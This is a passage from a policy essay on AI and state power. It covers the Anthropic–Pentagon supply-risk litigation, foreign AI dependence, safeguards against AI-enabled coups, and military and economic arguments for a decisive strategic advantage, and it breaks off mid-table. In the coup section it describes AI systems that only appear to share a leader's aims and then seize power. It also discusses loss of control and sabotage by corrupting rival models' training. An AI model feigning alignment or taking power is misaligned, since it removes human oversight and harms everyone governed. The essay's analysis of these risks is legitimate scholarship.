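The courts also looked at different parts of Anthropic's control over Claude. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and could not see what the Pentagon asked it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. But the appeals court noted that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not use AI "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

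These findings are compatible, because Anthropic had very little power over the copies of Claude that the Pentagon already had and much more over the new versions it would want next. But any supplier that trains new versions has the same power, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's models were no riskier than any other AI whose inner workings are hard to inspect. If the Pentagon replaced Anthropic, it would therefore still depend on a supplier with that power.

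Two episodes made the Pentagon worry that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic gave the appeals court media reports that linked this inquiry to the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

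The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. A commander could still reasonably object to having to phone a company in the middle of an operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court's similar concern that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail.

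The parties disagreed less about who should command the armed forces. MeriTalk reported that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Amodei had said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Judge Lin held that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. The parties disagreed more about whether a company may sell AI for some lawful purposes and not others, and whether the government may punish it for trying.

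Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic made a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. If a government can impose losses like that, few suppliers will refuse its demands for long, and the head of government will in practice control AI that appears to be partly under its supplier's control.

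But a company's veto over something the law allows is not obviously democratic either. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company with worse motives could use the same power to protect its profits. The case for letting suppliers refuse is strongest where the law has not caught up with the technology, which Amodei argued is true of surveillance. It would be weaker if Congress had debated and approved these uses.

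The government also still wanted Anthropic's products. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to use the company's new Mythos model. Judge Lin thought such projects were hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. They also suggest that a state may struggle to give up the strongest AI even when its leaders have publicly promised to.

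On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was continuing in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

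### Countries that buy their AI from abroad

Most governments are in a weaker position than the Pentagon, which could threaten to compel its supplier by law and had several other American companies to turn to. Few countries have a company that builds the most advanced models. The rest depend on a foreign company and on that company's government. In March 2025, during a disagreement over peace talks, the US government briefly suspended Ukraine's access to some American commercial satellite images. A government could restrict its companies' AI in the same way.

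A foreign customer could also lose its AI over a dispute it has no part in. American civilian agencies lost Claude because of an argument between Anthropic and the military. Anthropic could challenge the president's order in an American court, but a foreign health ministry that relied on the same model might struggle to bring a case there.

A government can reduce this risk by running an open model, which its developer has released for anyone to copy, on its own computers. Nobody can withdraw that copy, but it will gradually fall behind newer models, and its developer has already shaped how it behaves. The UAE's plan to keep at least 90% of its AI systems on secure government infrastructure would similarly help against a sudden shutdown, but not against a refusal to sell newer models or the chips to run them.

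A government can also build its own models. Schneier and Sanders praise Singapore for developing public models openly and with public services in mind. Such models may be much weaker than the best American ones, but a benefits office does not need the strongest AI. Dependence on foreign suppliers is more serious in areas such as cyber defence, where an attacker may have stronger AI.

Buying AI from abroad can even protect citizens from their own rulers. A foreign company might refuse to help a ruler track down opponents, and would be harder to intimidate than a local one. But this protection depends on the interests of the company and its government. During the Cold War, the superpowers that armed other states often tolerated, and sometimes supported, military rule in them.

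### What might prevent a takeover

Rival agencies and companies could keep one another in check. If the army, the police and the tax authority used AI from different companies, it would be much harder for one person to gain control of all of it. Forethought agrees, but points out that variety can be superficial. Most officers may choose the same AI adviser because it is the best, and several weapons manufacturers may use one company's AI to design their products.

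Competition between suppliers can also help a leader who wants obedience. When Anthropic held out, Hegseth told it that many other companies had never raised such concerns. Suppose five companies could supply a system, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing an improper demand. A leader who needs only one of them has about a 67% chance of finding a willing supplier. If each company runs a different part of the government and the leader needs all five, the chance that they all agree is about 0.03%. Having several suppliers therefore protects the public only if the leader cannot replace the ones that refuse.

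Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a top-secret clearance, and it tests each new Claude model before approving it for operations. Forethought accepts that militaries will be cautious, but expects competition between states to overcome that caution, especially if AI greatly speeds up weapons research. At present there is better evidence for caution, since American officers still decide whether to strike. But the Pentagon's insistence on "all lawful uses" shows that political leaders can be less cautious than the people who test the systems. A government might also be less cautious if it were losing a war than it is in peacetime.

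AI might refuse to take part in a coup, since companies already train their models to refuse harmful requests. But a government that buys a model can demand changes to what the model refuses. Forethought notes that today's military AI follows instructions and leaves its human operators responsible for obeying the law, which would provide no protection without those operators. The appeals court's ruling could make refusals rarer still. Although it concerned a company's restrictions rather than a model's refusal of an illegal order, suppliers may now worry that the Pentagon will treat any built-in refusal as a security risk.

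A leader who seizes power with AI could also lose it to the AI. Forethought describes a coup that succeeds at first, but then AI systems that had only appeared to share the leader's aims take power themselves. The leader could also lose power less dramatically, by approving decisions they cannot check, as the ministers in the imagined democracy did with budgets.

Either prospect might discourage a cautious leader. But a president who expects to go to prison after losing an election may accept the risk, and other leaders may not notice it, because people are most likely to attempt a coup with AI that seems trustworthy. The risk would also do little to protect citizens, who would lose their say when the coup succeeded, before the leader lost control of anything.

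## The military case for a decisive strategic advantage

A government that firmly controlled its AI at home might also hope to use it against other states. Its most ambitious goal would be a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This means a lead in technology and other resources that would allow a state or group to "achieve complete world domination", as quoted on the forum LessWrong by Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis.

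A decisive strategic advantage requires much more than being first or strongest. The United States is a useful test case because it had the world's only nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949.

| Term | Meaning | Did the United States have it from 1945 to 1949? |
|---|---|---|
| First-mover advantage | A benefit from being first, which may be small or brief | Yes, since nobody else had the bomb |
| Military superiority | Stronger forces than a rival's, and so a good chance of winning a war | Partly, since the Soviet Union had larger armies in Europe |
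| Deterrence | The ability to make an attack cost more than it is worth | Probably |
| Decisive strategic advantage | A lead large enough to make complete world domination possible | Probably not |

Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in early 1948, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States had about 50 atomic bombs at the time and a few dozen aircraft that could carry them. It supplied the city by air for almost a year. In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb of its own.

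The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for only four years. A more ruthless American government might have built bombs faster and threatened to use them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested using the monopoly to make Moscow accept international control of nuclear weapons. But Soviet armies could have overrun much of Western Europe before American bombing took effect, so even a nuclear monopoly was probably not enough for world domination.

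### The argument

The case for AI concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance" over those without it, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) report in *The Manhattan Trap*. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI speeds up weapons research and military command.
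2. A lead of months in AI therefore becomes a lead of years in military capability.
3. That lead is enough to defeat a rival with nuclear weapons.
4. The leader acts before others catch up.

Technological leads can win ordinary wars. In 1991 a US-led coalition with guided weapons and better sensors defeated Iraq's large army in a ground war of about 100 hours. The political scientist James Fearon writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold off Russian advances.

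There is also evidence that armed forces want AI for its speed. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to build AI into their conventional forces and their nuclear command systems.

The rest of the argument is mostly assumption. Nobody has shown that AI can turn a short lead into a long one, or that a country, whatever its lead, could safely disarm a rival whose nuclear forces can survive an attack. Most of the debate since 2024 has been about these two claims.

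### What replacing people would add

Even a state with the best AI in the world might make its forces faster by replacing its officers with AI instead of using it only to advise them. If six people in turn each take five minutes to check a missile warning, the order to respond comes after half an hour, which is too late for a missile that arrives in ten minutes. An AI system might respond in seconds. This speed matters a great deal in air defence but very little in deciding whether to start a war, because a government can usually wait a day before making that decision.

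AI-run forces would also need no recruits. Their size would depend on factories, chips and batteries. A country with a small population and a lot of industry would therefore gain most, while one with little industry might gain nothing.

Finally, a government might face less opposition at home if machines did the fighting. American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as more soldiers died. No country has yet fought a war mainly with robots, so no one knows whether voters would tolerate such a war for longer. Even if robots kept soldiers out of danger, a nuclear-armed enemy could still kill millions of civilians, so a government would have as much reason as before to avoid provoking one.

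Replacing people also removes those who might notice a mistake. In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an American intelligence report falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) states that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model. US forces prepared to board the ship, and officials found the error shortly before the operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

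Human analysts make serious mistakes too, as they did about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion, and we cannot tell from a single incident whether humans or AI systems are worse. But people caught this error because preparing to board a ship takes time. They would not have had that chance with a system designed to act within seconds. The Arms Control Association adds that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, so keeping an official in the chain of command may not help if the official has only a minute to decide.

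### From faster research to better weapons

Inventing a weapon is only part of getting it to an army. Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years, with four spent on research and design and six on testing, building factories and training troops. If AI makes research and design ten times faster and changes nothing else, the weapon takes 6.4 years. The whole process is about 1.6 times as fast, so a one-year lead in AI is worth about 1.6 years of ordinary military progress. That would be useful in a war but far from decisive.

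If robots also made the testing, building and training five times faster, the weapon would take 1.6 years, and a one-year lead would equal more than six years of ordinary progress. The claim that a lead of months can equal years of ordinary progress therefore depends heavily on automating factories and armies as well as laboratories.

Fearon doubts that this would happen quickly. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs production lines, thousands of small decisions, and agreement between organisations with different aims. Fearon therefore thinks AI's most important military effect may be to make one country's arms industry much more efficient than any other's. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly argues that AGI could bring strategic surprise only if a state integrates it into its military capabilities.

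Michael Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr concludes that there would be no single moment when a state could impose its will on everyone else.

But small steps can follow one another quickly. In July 2026 leading technologists warned that they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than people could follow. If that happened, a short lead could widen. Mateusz replies that nobody knows what conditions such self-improvement requires or where it would stop. This is probably the biggest uncertainty in the military argument, because a lead that kept growing could eventually overcome production delays that a fixed lead could not.

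### Could the leader defeat a nuclear-armed rival?

A country with a survivable nuclear force can absorb a first attack and still destroy some of the attacker's cities. Fearon argues that to escape this threat, a state with AGI would have to either destroy its rival's weapons before the rival could use them or build a near-perfect defence against them.

Destroying all of a country's nuclear weapons is very hard. Suppose a country has 200 of them and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%, and on average two survive. Even with a 99.9% chance for each weapon, there is about an 18% risk that at least one survives. With a 90% chance for each, the attacker has practically no chance of destroying them all.

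The attacker also cannot know which of these figures is right. Fearon points out that a first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together in advance. The defender's weapons would be on submarines, mobile launchers and aircraft, or buried in hidden stores, and the defender could add decoys or choose locations at random.

AI might also disable many weapons at once by hacking the system that commands them, a possibility that the assumption of independence leaves out. But nuclear forces already keep much of this system off outside networks and could isolate it further. The loss of communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored.

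A perfect defence looks even less likely. The defender would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably, and tell real warheads from large numbers of decoys. A rival could also attack without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities. Ukraine has already smuggled attack drones deep into Russia to strike airfields. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, they could move to large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

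Aschenbrenner thought AI could overcome such obstacles. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe a proposal in which better sensors would locate a rival's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones would disable them. Goldstein and Salib are unsure this would work, because nuclear weapons are fairly simple machines and physics limits how far useful information, such as engine noise, can travel through seawater.

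A newer argument relies more on lower costs than on dramatic inventions. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The country leading in AI could then build enough equipment to make a disarming strike realistic, while a rival with weaker AI struggled to build countermeasures in time.

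This is a better argument than one that assumes almost magical abilities, but many countermeasures are also cheap. A decoy costs much less than a missile, and a government can start hiding its weapons as soon as it sees its rival's factories expanding. A country that noticed late, or had only a few weapons in known places, would be in more danger.

Some nuclear states are already building up their arsenals or missile defences. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. China is enlarging its arsenal, France plans to enlarge its own, and the United States is building a missile defence called Golden Dome. Larger arsenals make a disarming strike harder, but they make any nuclear war worse.

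North Korea shows how little superiority can achieve against a nuclear state. It has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet Washington has been unable to stop its weapons programme and does not dare invade. Part of the reason is that Seoul, the capital of South Korea, is close enough to the border for conventional missiles to devastate it.

Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by risking nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. AI would therefore help least against a government fighting for its survival and most in disputes that matter less to the other side. Goldstein and Salib think an AI superpower could win most proxy wars, and that if China won the AI race, the United States could not credibly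 threaten nuclear war to stop it from expanding in the South China Sea. Other countries would lose a lot of influence, but nobody would dominate the world completely.

### Theft and sabotage

A lead also has to last long enough to be useful. Spies in the American bomb project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, helped the Soviet Union end the American nuclear monopoly sooner. AI may be even easier to steal, since a trained model is a set of files that a thief can copy, although running it at scale would still take many chips. Rivals can also learn from published research, products and former employees, which matters at least as much for economic leads as for military ones.

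Rivals that could not catch up might try to slow the leader down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". They expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for sole control of superintelligence, by secretly corrupting its models' training or, at the extreme, by attacking its data centres. This threat is supposed to deter states from trying.

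Mazarr does not find the threat credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither would know exactly when to attack, because no clear threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. A state might also finish its superintelligence before anyone attacked. Mazarr adds that the idea reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace between the superpowers depended on neither being able to gain from striking first. Under this approach, each would constantly be preparing to strike first.

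These are good objections to sabotage as a way of keeping the peace, but a weaker defence of decisive advantage, because a saboteur would not have to destroy a rival's entire AI industry to remove its lead. If the leader is six months ahead, a hidden fault that sets it back six months is enough. It is unknown whether spies could plant such a fault in a well-guarded project.

### Would the leader act?

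A state that reached superintelligence first would still have to decide what to do with it. *Contain and verify*, an essay by a former researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argues that a good outcome for the United States might require stopping China from ever reaching a certain level of AI capability. That would mean inspecting or destroying Chinese data centres for as long as the danger lasted.

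Mateusz observes that people who favour racing rarely explain how a state would turn military superiority into political control. The United States was much stronger than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to get the governments it wanted. A more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have driven off visitors. Outsiders could easily kill them, but no technology has let anyone win their cooperation by morally acceptable means.

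The comparison has limits, since nobody has much to gain from ruling North Sentinel. A leader in AI might also want less than the United States wanted in Afghanistan, because preventing a rival from building certain computers is a narrower aim than running its government. But in the late 1940s the United States had a strong reason to stop the Soviet Union from building the bomb, and it did not go to war over it. Goldstein and Salib think that a state with AGI might be tempted to attack its rivals before they got it too. Whether it did so would depend on who governed it and how sure they were of winning, which no theory of military technology can predict.

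### Two recent American strategies

RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy is meant to prepare the United States whether or not the first country to develop AGI gains a decisive advantage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think that an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage would seriously endanger the United States. They want the country to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. The strategy is not intended to win the race or slow it down.

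The idea comes from the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive an attack made the standoff more stable. Mazarr, who proposes a similar approach, gives examples of resilience such as spreading out data centres, hiding or hardening them, and keeping spare capacity. These measures would be useful whether AI's military effects are large or small. They would help least if superintelligence arrived suddenly and could defeat defences that people had designed years earlier. A rival might also see well-protected data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance.

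*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how it would change the balance between the United States and China. It concludes that building AGI would not automatically make a state dominant. The state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI did more cheaply than the alternatives and turn the results into wealth or power, and it might sometimes fail.

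CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could shift power: economic growth, influence over the information people see, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects. Loss of control could weaken a state, so the first country to build AGI could be the first to suffer from it. CNAS then divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. The phases may blur together if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived, which would make it very hard to base a policy on them.

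CNAS combines cautious conclusions with some aggressive advice. It recommends talks with China, whose leader discussed AI with President Trump in Beijing in May 2026. But it also advises the US government to run an exercise on when and how to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. Both measures make sense as insurance, but if China learned of them, it could reasonably conclude that Washington expects AGI to be decisive after all.

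### How a false belief could start a war

A state does not need a decisive advantage for others to fear it. Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the Rideout paper, argues in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection that peace depends on what leaders believe about AI. A government that thinks its rival will soon be capable of a disarming first strike may attack while it still can, even if such a strike is unrealistic. Goldstein and Salib describe a less obvious danger, which is that frightened states could let more people order a nuclear launch or build "dead hand" systems that launch automatically. Either would increase the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

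Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating even on the assumptions used to justify it. People who favour racing assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might think a limited attack on its data centres less risky than letting it finish. The United States could avoid this danger only if it kept an enormous project secret, or if its rivals did not understand the stakes or thought they could win the race themselves. The project could also destroy the country that built it, because AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous if it escaped control.

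Katzke and Futerman therefore see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does too. In the earlier example of two states, suppose the risks of war and loss of control reduce the reward for rushing alone from 5 points to 2, less than the 3 points each gains if both hold back. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections that raised its confidence from 40% to 60% would change its decision, but they could not do so in a single round of the original game.

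Other researchers are less sure that the reward for winning is so low. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) reports a study that found the race could turn into a prisoner's dilemma, with each country pushing ahead for fear of falling behind. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models the race as a game and finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. The models differ mainly in the assumed value of winning, which nobody can measure in advance.

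The self-defeating argument also works best against the most extreme claims. If a country pursued a large military lead that was well short of decisive, its rivals might complain and spend more on weapons rather than risk a war. For now, China's view seems closer to this. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition and see no approaching moment of defeat. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. An American crash programme could change China's view, and Mateusz warns that it might start the race it was meant to win.

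RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises give some idea of how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one scenario, in which participants had to advise the US president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked the government for support.

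Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' views of this advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

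The exercises cannot prove that believing in the advantage led participants to act aggressively, since those who already favoured a tough line on China may have been readier to believe in it. Their choices also had no real consequences. But participants had to decide how urgent the situation was before they could check whether AGI had arrived, and the main evidence for its arrival came from a company that wanted the government's help.

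## The economic case for a decisive strategic advantage

A country might also dominate the others without attacking them, if its economy grew until theirs hardly mattered. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could do this. He calls the analysis speculative and leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. That is a serious omission, because a country with a tiny economy and nuclear weapons can hold out against a far richer one, as North Korea does.

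### Why larger economies might grow faster

Countries keep their relative sizes if they all grow at the same exponential rate. If one economy produces 2 units a year and another produces 1, and both grow by 2% a year, the first will still be twice as large after a century.

This changes if an economy grows faster because it is larger. A country that becomes richer today can buy more machines, but it cannot use the money to make more workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and the new workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson illustrates this with an equation:

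Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Y(t) is a country's output after t years, Y0 is its output at the start, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate.

Suppose k is 0.01, two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and they neither trade nor copy each other's technology.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share of the total |
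|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2% | 98% |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so growth would have to hit some physical limit before then. Davidson also concedes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

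### Trade and missing suppliers

Real countries trade, so Davidson thinks growth would depend on the size of a whole trading bloc. If the follower in the example traded freely with two other countries of its size, and none of the three traded with the leader, the bloc would start with an output of 3 against the leader's 2. By year 30 the bloc would produce 30 and the leader 5, so the leader's share of the total would have fallen from 40% to 14%.

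A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could take it past half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the United States would reach about 70% if its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's. Britain is a loose guide because it started from a much smaller share. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so an alliance could meet the condition now.

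No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a country that stopped trading would have to reinvent them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with 60% of world output would still have 60% afterwards, and the loss would matter little if its economy then doubled every year. The leader might also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

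This assumes that everyone's output falls by the same proportion. If the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's fell only to half, the leader's share of total output would drop from 60% to 50% and it could no longer outgrow them. The result would depend heavily on who made the goods that are hardest to replace.

### Can rivals copy fast enough?

Davidson finds the next objection, which is based on technological diffusion, much harder to answer. When a technology spreads through trade, copying, hiring or theft, followers can skip much of the work of inventing it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technology that already existed.

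AI seems especially easy to copy. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better the more computing power it used on an answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. A rival can also train its own model on the output of a model that a company sells access to, or buy a robot and take it apart.

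Companies in the leading country would have strong reasons to sell their technology abroad. Suppose several American companies have AI that can design better robots. Most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries, so the companies compete to sell advice to German manufacturers, who build the robots in Germany and use them to help build the next generation there. Because the American companies undercut one another, the Germans may keep most of the profit. A US government that wanted to outgrow Germany would have to forbid these sales, which would make its own companies poorer and might lead their customers to buy from China instead.

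Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. Many Americans would dislike cutting off other democracies for the sake of dominance. An alliance that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries seems more likely to attempt this, and US export controls on AI chips are already a step in that direction. A small group that had seized power at home might also attempt it.

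Members of such an alliance would have a reason to hesitate. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts this fear would stop them, because a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and a single country's government could prevent its regions from breaking away. However, a shared ideology might not do much to reassure an alliance's smaller members.

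Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks copying may be too slow to close the gap. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that if innovation became 10 to 100 times faster, leaks and spying would speed up only a little, because they would still depend on people and their institutions. He has since made the same argument against Davidson's conclusion.

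A follower's engineers might need two years to take apart a foreign robot and learn to build it. If the leader is progressing 100 times faster than usual, it makes 200 years' worth of ordinary progress in that time, and the copy is worthless. If the follower has AI that speeds up copying tenfold, copying takes about ten weeks, but the leader still makes 20 years' worth of progress. The follower can keep up by copying only if its AI is nearly as good as the leader's. Davidson expects many countries to have such AI, perhaps because American companies will sell it to them, while Kokotajlo expects the leader to keep its best AI to itself.

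Historical evidence supports Davidson's view, though not conclusively. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo replies that an entire economy leaks much more than a single AI project. That is a good answer for the AI itself but a weaker one for the robots and factories it would design, because a leader trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to use them throughout its economy.

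In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo also points out that the 2019 essay confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival gains 10 new ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If the rival starts gaining 100 ideas a year because everyone is innovating faster, the same 30 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas, which is hard if most new ideas are public.

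If nobody shares anything, the lead in time stays the same while the lead in ideas grows. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Davidson's equation works the same way. In the example above, the follower reaches the leader's starting output in year 50 and then repeats the leader's path 50 years late. The leader therefore dominates only temporarily, unless it can use those years to stop the follower from growing in the same way.

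### Space and a single company

A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space that nobody uses yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have an enormous advantage even after its rivals had caught up technologically. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of these resources, which would preserve its lead without increasing it. Davidson leaves open whether the first country to arrive could take nearly everything. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming territory in space, but other countries might be unable to enforce it.

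Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, and thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". A company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals. But it would need machines as well as AI, and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Even if the company started with $1 trillion, its machines would have to double every month for nine months to overtake everyone else, which would give its own government time to notice the growth. Davidson had expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, but later decided that much faster doubling was more plausible, because the company's AI might improve a great deal before the company had to start expanding.

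### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Davidson's argument relies on growth that accelerates without limit. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) shows that a lead could also become permanent in less dramatic ways. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as an economic lead that reinforces itself until no policy realistically open to rivals would let them catch up. Whether the gap is growing or closing matters more than its size, so a country five times as rich as its rival does not have this advantage if the gap is closing. Having the advantage also does not mean that a country can force others to obey.

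The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them: the quality of their AI technology (Δx), how widely they deploy it (Δz), their hardware for running it (Δh) and their other capital, such as factories (Δκ). Each gap is a logarithm. Zero means that the blocs are equal, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 that it has a hundred times as much. The income gap follows from the others:

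Δy = α·Δκ + (1 − α)·(Δx + Δz)

Here α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. The leader begins with a head start that fades. After that, the gaps change each year as follows:

Change in Δx = λx·Δx + β·Δz

Change in Δz = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·(Δz − Δh)

Change in Δh = μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The term with τ applies only when hardware is scarce, meaning that the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap. In that case, only AI that the hardware can run counts, so Δh replaces Δz in the first equation and in the income gap.

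| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Whether a technology gap shrinks by itself (negative) or widens by itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI widely improves it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
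| μ | How much a higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The parameter λx represents diffusion. At a value of −0.14, copying alone would halve a technology gap in about five years. Two feedback loops counteract diffusion. In the first, wider use improves AI, and better AI leads to wider use. In the second, better AI raises income, which pays for hardware that allows wider use, and this use improves the AI again.

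Capital can adjust to productivity either immediately or gradually. This gives four cases, and Sytsma's Appendix A derives the conditions under which the gaps close in each one.

| | Capital adjusts fast | Capital adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
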